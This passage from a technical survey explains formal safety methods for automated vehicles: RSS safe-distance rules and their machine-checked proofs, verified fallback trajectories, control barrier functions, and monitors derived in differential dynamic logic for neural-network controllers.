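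A car behind a lorry with weak brakes therefore cannot safely use the lorry's true braking in the formula. In the example, this would give a safe distance of zero, although the car needs 8.3 metres even if it responds instantly. If the car assumes that the lorry can brake at 8 m/s², the formula gives 18.75 metres, which is safe but longer than necessary. *Safe and Protected* (Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2022 Sidorenko and colleagues derived a separate formula for followers with stronger brakes than the vehicle ahead.

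### Side by side, head-on and at junctions

On a road with several lanes, two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways. RSS defines a safe sideways distance the same way as d. The distance must leave a small margin after both cars drift towards each other for ρ seconds and then brake their sideways motion. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe, and the required response depends on which became unsafe last. Two cars driving side by side are always too close lengthways, so if one drifts towards the other, the response is to stop drifting. If a car closes in on another in the same lane, the response is to brake.

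When two cars approach each other head-on in one lane, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. The car on the wrong side has to brake harder. At junctions, a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other route. A car with priority may drive normally, but it must brake, even at a green light, if someone enters its path while the car still has room to stop.

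A car in traffic has to respond to many others at once. It can deal with each of them separately because, for motion along the lane, each response only sets an upper limit on its acceleration, and the strictest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this could easily fail if a car also had to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, since it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead. The proof would then have to cover all the vehicles together.

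### No collisions, or no collisions caused

The stronger of RSS's two claims is that if all cars respond as required, none collide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia" and prove it for roads with parallel lanes, then extend the definitions to junctions and other layouts.

The weaker claim is that a compliant car among drivers who may not comply will not run into the car ahead, provided that the car ahead neither brakes harder than c nor reverses. The compliant car can still be hit from behind or from the side. On a motorway, a car surrounded by others in the middle lane cannot escape if one of them swerves into it, and no car can rule out such situations if it is driven at all. RSS does require a car to brake or swerve to avoid a collision caused by others' mistakes when it can do so without endangering anyone else. This duty reduces the number of collisions, but no theorem gives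 the number that remain.

The guarantee for a single car is therefore that it will not cause a collision, and the rules define what counts as causing one. Suppose a pedestrian waits at a red light beside a zebra crossing, then steps out when an approaching car can no longer stop. Under RSS the car is not responsible, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that it may pass the waiting pedestrian at normal speed, although many human drivers would slow down.

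Hasuo suggests that the rules could settle legal liability, because a manufacturer could show that its car had followed them. A proof can show that a response avoids a collision under stated assumptions, but the five principles are informal, and Hasuo says the argument linking them to the response is not a theorem in the strict sense. A court could also decide that reasonable care requires more than satisfying the formulas.

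### Checking the proof by machine

Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, checked RSS with Isabelle and criticised the original proof but not its conclusion. In their reconstruction, the proof relies on the inference that two braking cars did not collide during an interval if the follower was behind at both the start and the end. The lorry example shows why this inference is invalid. The criticism seems somewhat harsh, since the 2017 derivation of the safe distance did compare the cars' speeds, but the machine-checked proof makes every such step explicit.

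Their proof uses the stronger condition that the follower's stopping point is always behind the leader's. They distinguish the car's response time from the interval between two observations of the traffic, and prove that the condition continues to hold over any interval shorter than the response time. The proof for two cars took about 700 lines, and extending it to any number of cars in a lane took another 100.

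Crisafulli and colleagues also proved that a shorter distance is safe. The original formula assumes that the follower accelerates as hard as it can until it responds, but the shorter distance uses the acceleration the follower has actually chosen. If the follower holds a steady 30 m/s in the example above, that acceleration is zero instead of 3 m/s², and the safe distance falls from 83.2 to 71.3 metres. A car can then ease off as the gap closes, instead of alternating between accelerating and braking. With a response time of one cycle, this is the same test that the monitor applied in front of the wall, except that the leader's braking distance is added to the clear road ahead.

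The sideways case was the hardest to prove, although the 2017 paper had presented it as straightforward. A car that is too close to the one ahead can stop, but cars can move sideways in either direction, and the proof needed 64 case distinctions. The same theorem also applies to keeping cars in their lane if the lane's edges count as two additional vehicles.

All these results assume perfect sensors, correct identification of every road user, and drivers who all follow the rules. They also assume that each car's acceleration is constant between observations. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) instead describes the cars' motion with differential equations in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The paper uses dL to state when RSS is correct and when it is optimal.

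### Rules that also reach a goal

A car can obey RSS and still fail to get where it needs to go. For example, a car with a fault may need to cross two lanes to stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder. If it only keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, it may be stuck in its lane until it has passed that place.

Hasuo's group dealt with this in goal-aware RSS, using a logic called dFHL that extends a classic method for proving programs correct. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that a statement in this logic has four parts: a precondition P, a manoeuvre α, a postcondition Q and a safety condition S. It means that if P holds at the start, α ends with Q true, and S holds throughout. For a car pulling over, Q requires the car to have stopped at the chosen place, and S rules out collisions. Because the manoeuvre has to end, the statement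 covers progress as well as safety.

The logic lets engineers join manoeuvres, so they can treat a complicated situation as a chain of simpler ones. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) gives the basic rule that if one manoeuvre leads from A to B and another from B to C, then performing them in order leads from A to C.

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) divides pulling over into four steps. The car prepares to merge between two others, changes to the middle lane, changes to the shoulder, and stops. The method works backwards from the goal. To stop at the target, a car on the shoulder must still be at least its braking distance, v²/2b, away from it. The previous step must end with that much distance left, while also keeping the car a safe distance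 behind the vehicle ahead in the middle lane. Repeating this reasoning for the earlier steps gives a condition that the car can check before it begins.

On the shoulder, the response is to hold speed and then brake. At 20 m/s, with 150 metres to go and b = 4 m/s², the car drives on for five seconds, covers 100 metres, and stops in the remaining 50. The calculation assumes that the other vehicles hold constant speeds, so arrival is no longer guaranteed if a driver in the middle lane closes the gap.

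#### Allowing for a delayed switch

Kobayashi and colleagues used these rules in a Simplex monitor, with the response as the fallback. In their model, the planner still drives for the current cycle after the monitor triggers a switch. Simpler descriptions of Simplex omit this delay.

Suppose the cycle lasts one second, the car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 4 m/s², and it is travelling at 20 m/s, 110 metres from the target. If the planner accelerates for one cycle, the car is then 89 metres away at 22 m/s and needs 60.5 metres to stop, so a monitor that checks one cycle ahead leaves the planner in control. In the next cycle the monitor's test fails, but the planner accelerates once more before the switch takes effect. The car is then 66 metres away at 24 m/s and needs 72 metres to stop, so it overshoots the target.

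The monitor must look two cycles ahead, assuming full acceleration in both. Kobayashi and colleagues found this condition while trying to complete the proof in Event-B, a method for developing a model in steps and proving that each step is consistent with the previous one. They modelled the last two manoeuvres in detail and outlined the other two.

Each rule of this kind covers one type of situation, and there are very many types. Where no rule applies, the planner drives without any guarantee. Hasuo argues that an incomplete set of rules is still worth using in a monitor, because it protects the car wherever a rule does apply.

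### When the car may lose its brakes

RSS assumes that a car can always brake at b. In electric cars, protection mechanisms may break this assumption, such as a battery controller that cuts power when a cell's voltage is too high. Hoffmann and colleagues extended RSS to use a prediction of when such a mechanism will act.

Let T be the time until the car may lose its brakes. Braking at b from speed v, the car needs v/b seconds to stop. If T is shorter, it has to brake at v/T instead. At 20 m/s with b = 4 m/s², a stop takes five seconds, so a car that may lose its brakes in three seconds must brake at 6.7 m/s². This does not endanger a compliant driver behind, who already allows for braking of up to c. If braking at c is not enough, the car has to look for a way to swerve. It also brakes early on a clear road if waiting for a hazard would leave too little time to stop.

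In a CARLA simulator test, the ego vehicle received a warning one second before a battery fault was due to shut it down. With standard RSS, it had begun to overtake when the shutdown locked its wheels, and it stopped partly outside its lane. With the extension, it stopped in its lane before the shutdown. It had time to do so because it had already slowed behind the car ahead. One second of braking at 8 m/s² can stop a car only from 8 m/s or less, and a car travelling at 30 m/s would need 3.75 seconds of warning.

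Hoffmann and colleagues add these adjustments to the original induction and conclude that no collisions occur even when a protection mechanism acts. This holds only if every warning comes early enough for the car to carry out its response. The proof must also assume this, because their formulas include cases in which no permitted braking is sufficient.

### Right of way without a coordinator

RSS compares cars in pairs. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* keeps the idea that each car has its own free space, but the car calculates this space from what it can see and the right-of-way rules. Bozga and Sifakis distinguish between driving along a road, merging into a road or lane, and crossing a junction.

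On an open road, the car's free space ends at or before the vehicle ahead, depending on the speed limits. Merging and crossing have two phases. In the cautious phase, the space ends at the sign or traffic light, so the car can always stop there. The second phase begins once a clearance condition holds. The space then extends to the next vehicle beyond the junction, and the car proceeds.

At a give-way sign, let T be the time the ego vehicle needs to get through, V the speed limit on the main road, and D the distance of the nearest approaching car from the junction. The condition is

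V × T + B(V) ≤ D.

The first term is the furthest the approaching car can travel in the meantime, and the second is the distance it then needs to stop. For a car that starts from rest, accelerates at 2.5 m/s² and must cover 15 metres, T is about 3.5 seconds. If the main road's limit is 50 km/h and cars brake at 3.4 m/s², the approaching car must be at least 77 metres away. At a limit of 90 km/h, the distance is 179 metres.

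The other situations work similarly:

- **Traffic lights.** The light must be green and the junction clear. The car must be able to reach the light within the duration of the yellow phase, and to leave the junction before the other direction turns green.
- **All-way stops.** The car that stopped first goes first. Ties need an extra rule, such as a fixed order of entrances.
- **Lane changes.** The car behind in the new lane must have room to stop, as must the ego vehicle behind the car ahead there, and the neighbouring cars must not be signalling a lane change of their own. Overtaking consists of two such changes.

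Where the view is limited, the car assumes that a vehicle is just out of sight. If the car is waiting on a side road, it assumes that this vehicle is approaching at the speed limit. In the 50 km/h example, a car waiting at the sign needs 77 metres. If a hedge hides everything more than 60 metres away, the car will never go, even if the main road is empty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add assumptions about what hidden road users may reasonably do, so that the car doesn't have to plan for the most extreme case, in which any hidden spot may hold a car at any speed.

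#### Joining the policies

A car that is safe in each situation could still get into trouble when it passes from one to the next. Bozga and Sifakis rule this out with four assumptions:

- Stretches of ordinary road separate merges and junctions, so a car never has to deal with two at once.
- The furthest point a car can see never moves back towards it, its view along side roads never shrinks, and at the entrance to a junction it can see the whole junction.
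- Changes of speed limit are well separated, and limits never rise on the approach to a junction.
- The cycle is short enough that a car at the speed limit covers no more than its braking distance in one cycle. With a lowest limit of 5 km/h and braking at 3.4 m/s², this means about 0.2 seconds.

The proof is an induction like the one with a coordinator, but here the clearance conditions keep the free spaces from overlapping. They also ensure that any vehicle that pulls out in front of a car leaves that car room to stop. Each vehicle has to consider only the few nearby, however many there are in total.

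Some of the assumptions are easy to break in traffic. A bus that pulls up beside the waiting car can suddenly shorten its view along the main road. Speeding also breaks the clearance condition, since a car travelling at 60 km/h in the 50 km/h zone would have to be 99 metres away instead of 77. Cars following one another keep the same long gaps as with a coordinator. As of 2024, nobody had tried the method in simulation.

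### Choosing the parameters

NVIDIA's Safety Force Field, published in 2019, rests on a similar agreement. Each road user claims the places it would occupy, and when, if it started its safety procedure (usually braking) now. Everyone must act before two claims overlap. Unlike with reserved spaces, two cars may claim the same piece of road at different times. A car again needs to know how hard others can brake to calculate the claims.

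IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model should include, such as their maximum braking and longest response time, but does not set values for them.

Critics can fairly object that a developer who may choose these values can make almost any following distance comply. In the first example, raising the follower's guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² halves the safe distance, and the theorem is equally valid for both. Hasuo quotes a published set of values (ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 m/s²) that gives 69.9 metres at 30 m/s.

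Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept a trade-off in choosing the parameters. A higher value of c makes the assumption about the leader true more often but requires longer gaps. In the extreme, every car would have to treat the one ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They argue that regulators should set the values, with different ones for human drivers, automated cars and slippery roads. This would prevent developers from choosing whatever suits them, and explicit numbers are easier to dispute than behaviour implicit in a planner. But regulators would still need evidence of how hard cars really brake, which the proof cannot provide.

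Setting b below what the follower's brakes can deliver also leaves a safety margin that the theorem does not include. Suppose the follower keeps 83.2 metres back because it assumes the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but the leader brakes at 10 m/s². A follower that brakes at only 4 m/s² would then need 94.4 metres, so it could crash. If its brakes can deliver 8 m/s² and it uses them fully, it needs only 32.4 metres. Setting b to the limit of the brakes allows a much shorter following distance but removes this margin.

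## Keeping a verified way to stop

The proofs so far rest on a condition that describes safe states, such as having room to stop. This condition is hard to write down when the safest response is to swerve onto the hard shoulder, or to finish overtaking before braking. A monitor can avoid this difficulty by applying the induction to plans instead. The car always has a complete trajectory that ends safely and that the monitor has already verified. The planner can replace it only with another trajectory of the same kind.

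### The induction over plans

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, assemble each verified trajectory from two pieces. It follows the planner's trajectory for as long as that is safe, then branches off into a fallback that brakes, or swerves and then brakes. Each cycle runs as follows:

1. While the car follows its current verified trajectory, the planner proposes a new one, starting where the car will be when the next cycle begins.
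2. The monitor predicts where other road users could be, and finds the last point on the proposal from which the car can still reach safety.
3. It calculates a fallback from that point, and checks that the whole combined trajectory avoids the predicted positions.
4. If the check succeeds before the next cycle begins, the new trajectory replaces the old one.
5. Otherwise, the car stays on the old trajectory, and carries out the old fallback if it gets that far.

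The invariant is that the car is following a trajectory that the monitor has verified for all future time. It holds for a parked car, whose trajectory is to stay where it is. Suppose it holds in one cycle. If the monitor accepts a new trajectory, it has verified that trajectory for all future time. Otherwise, the car continues on the old trajectory, which is still safe because the monitor verified all of it. The invariant therefore holds in the next cycle too.

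The proof holds no matter why a new trajectory is missing. If the planner crashes, a proposal fails or a check is slow, the car stays on its old trajectory. The monitor must discard an approval that arrives late, because the car may no longer be where the proposed trajectory starts. Safety then doesn't depend on a separate time limit, as long as the computer that operates the brakes has stored the whole trajectory, including the fallback, and can run it on its own.

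Late checks still cause unnecessary braking, and checks are most likely to run late in heavy traffic, when the monitor has more vehicles to consider. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff therefore produce a rough, overcautious result first and refine it while time remains.

### Where other road users could be

Planners usually rely on the most likely movement of each road user, but a proof must also cover unlikely movements. Set-based prediction calculates every position that a road user could reach, under stated limits, in each successive short time interval. A trajectory passes only if, in every interval, the ego vehicle stays clear of all positions that other road users could reach.

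In a single lane, take a vehicle at position s with speed u that can brake or accelerate at up to c. While it is still moving, its position after t seconds lies between

s + ut − ct²/2 and s + ut + ct²/2.

With c = 5 m/s², the value Pek and Althoff used for other vehicles in their test drives, the two ends of the predicted range are 5 metres apart after one second, 20 after two and 45 after three. The predictions would soon fill the road without further limits, but traffic rules narrow them. If the vehicle is already at the speed limit and will not exceed it, the upper end becomes s + ut and the range halves.

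Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, predict where other vehicles could go using three limits: physical acceleration, lane rules such as speed limits and the ban on reversing, and the duty of certain vehicles to keep a safe distance from the ego vehicle. Each limit gives a predicted area, and a vehicle that respects all three must be where these areas overlap, so the ego vehicle has to avoid only the overlap. If a vehicle breaks a rule, the program relaxes or drops that rule in later predictions. This protects the next plan but not the current one, which the monitor verified assuming the vehicle would obey.

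An old trajectory stays safe as long as everyone stays within the limits, because the check covered whatever the others have done since. To account for vehicles that the sensors had not yet detected, Pek and Althoff place an imaginary stationary obstacle at the edge of the car's field of view, so that the car can always stop on visible road.

### Where a fallback may end

To rule out a crash just after the checked period, the fallback must end in an invariably safe state, from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely. Pek and Althoff use two quick tests to identify such states. A state passes if the car is far enough behind the vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it by braking, even if that vehicle makes an emergency stop. It also passes if the car has room to swerve into a neighbouring lane and would be at a safe distance from the traffic there.

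For a stationary obstacle, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the two distances are

- v²/2b + 0.3v to brake;
- v(√(2w/a) + 0.3) to swerve, where w is the sideways distance to the next lane and a is the sideways acceleration.

The test car's settings were b = 4 m/s², a = 8 m/s² and w = 3.5 metres. At 12.5 m/s, the car needs 23.3 metres to brake but only 15.4 to swerve. Below 7.5 m/s, braking takes less distance than swerving. The monitor starts the fallback at the last state on the planner's trajectory that passes either test, so it intervenes as late as it safely can.

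In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) prove in general that a vehicle that passes a safety check covering the next few seconds will stay safe indefinitely if it ends that period in a safe set and a controller can hold it there. For a car, that controller may only have to keep the brakes on.

### A van in one lane

Suppose the ego vehicle follows a van at a gap of 30 metres, with both travelling at 20 m/s. The ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² and the van at no more than 8 m/s². Every second, the planner proposes to hold the current speed for one second, and the monitor adds full braking as the fallback. Assume for now that measuring and checking take no time. Since the van can brake harder, the monitor only has to compare where the two vehicles would stop.

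| Time | Ego vehicle's front | Van's rear | Nearest point where the van could stop | Where the new plan would stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m, at 20 m/s | 30 m, at 20 m/s | 55.0 m | 53.3 m | Accept |
| 1 s | 20 m, at 20 m/s | 49 m, at 18 m/s | 69.3 m | 73.3 m | Reject |
| 2 s | 37 m, at 14 m/s | 67 m, at 18 m/s | 87.3 m | 67.3 m | Accept |

In the first second, the van slows gently to 18 m/s. The ego vehicle can no longer safely hold its speed for another second, so it starts the fallback braking it verified at the start, which would stop it at 53.3 metres. The van then stops slowing, and after the ego vehicle has braked for one second, the monitor accepts a new plan, so the ego vehicle doesn't come to a stop.

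As in the proof of RSS, the van's stopping point cannot move back towards the ego vehicle as long as the van brakes no harder than 8 m/s², so the first plan remained safe.

If the approval at two seconds had arrived 0.2 seconds late, the car would already have slowed to 12.8 m/s, and the approved plan would have started from the wrong speed. The car would have kept braking until a later plan passed. A real monitor's measurements are slightly old by the time it finishes computing, so it has to allow for the delay. At 20 m/s, each tenth of a second of delay adds 2 metres to the gap it requires.

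### Choosing when to switch

A monitor that tests only one moment for starting the fallback may reject a good plan. For example, a car halfway through overtaking may have no room to pull back in now but plenty in four seconds. Agrawal and Panagou's method, gatekeeper, tries many switching times. Each candidate follows the planner until the switch and the fallback afterwards, and gatekeeper commits to the valid candidate that departs least from the plan. If none is valid, the vehicle keeps its previous commitment. The search takes little computation because the switching time is its only unknown. In a simulated formation flight, gatekeeper found nearly optimal solutions in 1% of the time a general optimiser needed.

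In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare gatekeeper with model predictive shielding, which tests only a switch to the fallback at the end of the coming cycle. They prove that gatekeeper accepts the planner's action in every state where model predictive shielding does. They also simulated a motorway where the car's lane was clear ahead, the next lane held a moving vehicle and the lane beyond it was empty. The fallback was to change to the empty lane. Over five trials, the planner was in control 100% of the time with gatekeeper and 67.5% of the time with model predictive shielding. Average computing times were 3.6 and 2.6 milliseconds, respectively.

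The advantage depends on predicting traffic well far ahead, which in this test meant up to six seconds before the switch and three seconds after it. Set-based predictions would be very wide by then, so fewer long plans would pass. A plan with a late switch may also include a stretch with no escape. The car must then follow the plan exactly, because braking early could take it outside what the monitor verified.

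### Tests on cars and robots

Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tried an early version of set-based checking on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, extended the approach to arbitrary urban traffic. They aimed for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. They tested it on critical scenes recorded in real traffic, and the car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored other road users. Because recorded road users cannot react to the car, these tests could not show how people would respond to its fallbacks.

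Pek and Althoff also made 127 test drives in a BMW 7 Series, using foam dummies and simulated vehicles as obstacles. For some drives they wrote a deliberately bad planner, which chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. In one, it accelerated towards a foam car, and the fallback stopped the BMW just before it hit the foam car. The BMW avoided a collision in every drive. These drives show that a real car can follow the calculated fallbacks, but the traffic in them was simple.

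Pek and Althoff estimated how often the monitor would intervene in ordinary driving by running it on recordings of a human driver, whose inputs stood in for the planner's proposals. The driver covered a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times in afternoon traffic. In the drive with the most interventions, the monitor found a fallback in 6,056 of 6,157 checks. Pek and Althoff examined the other 101 by hand and judged the intervention justified in 47, most often because the driver was following too closely.

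The remaining 54 were false alarms. Missing right-of-way rules caused 33 of them, and numerical failures in the software caused 14. The other 7 came from a vehicle that had driven off the map. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. Prediction took 20 milliseconds on average, and planning the fallback took 16.

#### Real-time reachability on a model car

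Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, put a monitor on the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car with a small onboard computer. The planners they monitored included a neural network trained by imitation. In each control period, the monitor assumes that the car will keep executing the planner's latest command and calculates where that could take it:

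1. It divides the look-ahead period into ten steps, and for each step calculates boxes that contain every state the car could reach, given errors in its sensors and model.
2. It checks the boxes against the track edges, the obstacles and the predicted positions of opponents.
3. If time remains, it halves the step length and repeats the calculation, which makes the boxes tighter.
4. If the last completed check finds an overlap, a safety controller takes over. The planner regains control after 30 safe periods in a row, or 1.5 seconds.

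Each repetition takes about twice as long as the one before, so the monitor stops when the estimated time for the next one exceeds the time left. Stopping early is safe because coarse boxes are always too large, so they can only cause extra alarms. The car's operating system did not guarantee timing, so the monitor occasionally missed a deadline.

This design lacks two parts of the induction. It checks the planner's command over a limited time ahead, but not whether the safety controller could still avoid a crash afterwards. It also assumes that opponents hold their speed and direction, so the prediction does not cover an opponent that brakes. Musau and colleagues show how to fit reachability calculations onto a small computer, but their check does not guarantee that the car always has a way to stop.

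#### Certified stopping for indoor robots

Zheng and colleagues tested a planner that must prove where a robot will stop before the robot sets off. The robot, which measures 90 by 62 centimetres, has to pass through a doorway, turn, and stop within 5 centimetres of a target. Tracking and braking errors mean it could stop anywhere in a small area, so the plan passes only if that whole area lies within the target. If a plan fails only this test, the planner shifts the final stretch by up to 35 centimetres and checks everything again.

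With 15 seconds of computing time, the planner certified 61 of 139 tasks derived from real floor plans. A version that neither shifted failed plans nor reused earlier calculations certified 44. The best conventional planner in the comparison found routes for 119 tasks, but only 13 of those routes passed after conversion to the certified format. The conversion caused some of that loss, but finding a route is clearly much easier than finding one that ends in a proven stop.

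A car at 20 m/s would travel 300 metres in the 15 seconds that a stationary robot can spend waiting for a certificate. The work is still relevant to cars because it states precisely what must hold between plans. Every state in which the robot might have stopped must be an acceptable start for the next plan. A monitor that may brake at any moment must also have checked braking from every point along the plan, not only from the end. Zheng and colleagues prove safety for a finite series of plans, but not that the next plan will exist.

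### Control barrier functions

The methods above check trajectories. A control barrier function limits the command at each instant instead, and is the continuous counterpart of an inductive invariant. It is a function h of the car's state that is zero or positive on the safe set. The rule is that h may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero:

dh/dt ≥ −kh, where k is a positive constant.

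If h starts positive, it stays at or above h(0)e^(−kt), which never reaches zero. If h starts at zero, it cannot fall below zero.

For the wall example, let h be the spare room, g − v²/2b. With acceleration a, it changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), so the rule becomes

a ≤ b(kh/v − 1).

A car at 20 m/s with 45 metres of clear road and b = 6 m/s² has 11.7 metres to spare. With k = 1 per second, the rule requires it to brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. With k = 2, it may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². When no room is left, h = 0 and the rule requires full braking for any k. A small k therefore makes the car start braking early and gently.

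A safety filter applies the rule by solving a small optimisation problem at every control step to find the permitted command closest to the planner's. It often adjusts the command only slightly where another monitor would have to reject it.

The hard part is finding a suitable h. The gap g alone does not work because it shrinks at the rate v however hard the car is braking at that instant, so at high speed no command could satisfy the rule. One remedy, called a backup control barrier function, is to simulate the fallback from the current state and let h be the smallest safety margin along the way. In the motorway test by Kim and colleagues, this took 27.9 milliseconds per step and left the planner's command unchanged only 60.8% of the time.

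#### DualShield

*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) obtains h from a game between two drivers. The ego vehicle tries to keep its distance, and the other driver makes the most dangerous manoeuvres possible within set limits. The function V gives the smallest clearance that the ego vehicle can secure over the next second. Calculating V in advance for about 41 million combinations of relative position, direction and speed took three hours.

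DualShield uses V twice. Its planner is a diffusion model, which starts with random commands and improves them step by step, and a penalty based on V steers it away from dangerous plans. The planner can still choose a dangerous plan if it makes faster progress, so the penalty doesn't guarantee safety. The guarantee comes from the second use of V, a barrier filter that corrects the plan's first command before the car executes it.

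The guarantee has gaps even in the model. V covers only the next second, so it can be positive when a later crash is already unavoidable. The filter handles each nearby vehicle separately, although escaping from one may mean steering towards another. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the optimisation allows the filter to violate them with a large penalty, so that it always produces a command.

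Yang and colleagues simulated 100 quarter-scale U-turns in front of two other cars, which sometimes accelerated to block the turn. DualShield completed all 100 without a collision. A diffusion planner without V collided in 10% of its trials. A different type of planner using the same V had no collisions but completed only 80% of the turns. This fits the idea that the filter prevents crashes and the guidance helps the car finish, but the comparison did not include DualShield with either part switched off. Even if the trials were fully independent, 100 without a collision could not rule out a collision rate just under 3% at 95% confidence.

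### Cost, caution and assumptions

| Method | Computing during the drive | Main source of caution | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified fallback trajectories (Pek and Althoff) | Under 40 ms for prediction and fallback | Predictions cover every legal movement and widen with time | Others obey the modelled rules, and the car can follow its fallback |
| Real-time reachability (Musau and colleagues) | As much as fits into a fixed time | Boxes are larger than necessary, especially when time is short | Opponents hold speed and direction, and the safety controller works |
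| Control barrier function (DualShield) | 780 ms per step, including the planner | The other driver behaves as badly as the limits allow | A permitted command always exists, and the filter acts almost continuously |

The computing times come from different machines and tasks, so they are only a rough guide. Wang and Althoff compared the two kinds of check more directly by applying both to a planner trained by trial and error, in scenarios from recorded German motorway traffic. They found set-based prediction more suitable for long planning horizons. The barrier function they tested relied on worst-case behaviour by other drivers, which becomes impractical over longer periods, whereas traffic rules keep set-based predictions narrower.

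A car with a verified fallback also has a safe plan to follow if the next command is late, whereas a barrier filter calculates only the current command. In the example with k = 2, the filter allows the car to accelerate at 1 m/s². If the next command arrives half a second later, the car is travelling at 20.5 m/s and needs 35.0 metres to stop, but only 34.9 metres of road are left. DualShield is meant to update its command every 0.1 seconds, but Yang and colleagues report an average computing time of 0.78 seconds. The simulation could pause until each result was ready, but a car on a road would have to keep driving on an old command.

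## From a proved model to a running monitor

The guarantees so far are theorems about models, in which positions are exact and a few inequalities describe the controller. A real car runs compiled software that often includes a neural network. To extend a theorem to that software, engineers derive the monitor's test from the proved model. They must then show that the running code performs this test correctly and that the car moves as the model predicts.

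### A one-dimensional car in dL

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the method with a deliberately oversimplified car. The car has a position p on a line and must keep p above zero, which acts as the wall. Its controller sets the velocity v, with immediate effect, at least once every T seconds. A negative velocity moves the car towards the wall.

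They write the model in differential dynamic logic (dL), as a program that includes a differential equation. One cycle of the program has two parts:

- The control envelope is `v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0)`. The first command gives v an arbitrary value. The second permits that value only if the car would still be at a positive position after T seconds.
- The motion is `t := 0; {p' = v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T}`. It sets a clock to zero and lets the position change at the rate v for any time up to T.

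Unlike a controller, a control envelope permits many actions without choosing between them, so a proof about the envelope covers every controller that stays within it.

In dL, a star repeats a program any number of times, and square brackets mean "after every possible run". The safety claim is

`T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(control; motion)*] p > 0`.

In words, if a car starts at a positive position, its position will still be positive after any number of cycles, whichever permitted velocities its controller chooses.

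Prebet and colleagues prove this by induction over the loop, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL. The invariant is p > 0 and T > 0. At the start of a cycle p is positive, and the envelope ensures that p + Tv is positive too. The car's position during the cycle lies between these two values, so it stays positive too. "No collision now" works as an invariant here because this car can stop instantly, whereas it failed for the car that needed room to brake.

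### Turning the envelope into a test

The proof is finished before the car drives, so the monitor doesn't have to prove anything on the road. It only has to check whether each decision lies within the envelope. ModelPlex, a method that Mitsch and Platzer developed for dL, produces a formula for this check. It applies the logic's own proof rules to the envelope until no program commands remain, only arithmetic on the values before and after a decision. With a plus sign marking the values afterwards, the formula for the one-dimensional car is

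p⁺ = p and p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0.

The decision must leave the car's position unchanged, choose a permitted velocity and reset the clock. Suppose T is half a second and the car is 3 metres from the wall. A velocity of −5 m/s passes because the car would still be half a metre from the wall at the end of the cycle, but −7 m/s fails because the car would hit the wall before then.

If the formula is true, the envelope allows the decision, so the safety proof covers it. Because the formula is derived by proof, no programmer has to translate the model's conditions into a test by hand, which is a common source of error.

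*Slow Down, Move Over* does the same for RSS. Its monitor has one branch for a safe gap and another for the required response when the gap is too short. In one simulation, a faulty controller accelerated for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, and braking then would have prevented the collision that followed. The alarm also showed which condition the controller had violated, which helps locate the bug.

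Angle brackets in dL mean "after some possible run". *Slow Down, Move Over* uses them to prove that the RSS distance is no longer than necessary under its worst-case assumptions. If the cars start even slightly closer together, at least one run of the model ends in a collision.

### Override, choose or verify in advance

Prebet and colleagues describe three ways to use a ModelPlex formula with a neural network. In one, a monitor generated with the VeriPhy tools tests the network's chosen action and replaces it with a fallback if the action fails the test.

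Justified Speculative Control (JSC) is a form of shielding. Many networks assign a probability to each possible action, and JSC executes the most likely action that passes the test. It can also restrict the network to permitted actions during training.

The VerSAILLE method applies the formula before the car drives. A program searches the invariant for any state in which the network's output would fail the test. For the one-dimensional car, it would have to show that whenever p > 0, the network's velocity v⁺ satisfies p + Tv⁺ > 0. If no counterexample exists, the network can drive without a monitor. This is useful when no obvious fallback is available, but the search takes a lot of computation and must be repeated whenever the network changes.

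### The highway challenge

In 2025, ABZ, a conference on formal modelling, set its participants the shared problem of preventing a car driven by a neural network from crashing on a simulated motorway. The simulator, highway-env, came with networks already trained to drive in it.

Prebet and colleagues modelled two cars in a single lane. The ego vehicle reacts at least once every T seconds, possibly at irregular intervals, and its brakes deliver at least a guaranteed minimum braking force. The other car may change its acceleration at any moment. The invariant for following compares the cars' stopping points in the same way as RSS. KeYmaera X checks the proof, which has about 21,000 steps, in 15 seconds.

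They also proved the case in which the ego vehicle is in front and the car behind may accelerate into it, where the fallback is to speed up. The two proofs are separate, so they do not show that a car between two others could meet both conditions at once. The experiments cover only the case in which the ego vehicle follows another car.

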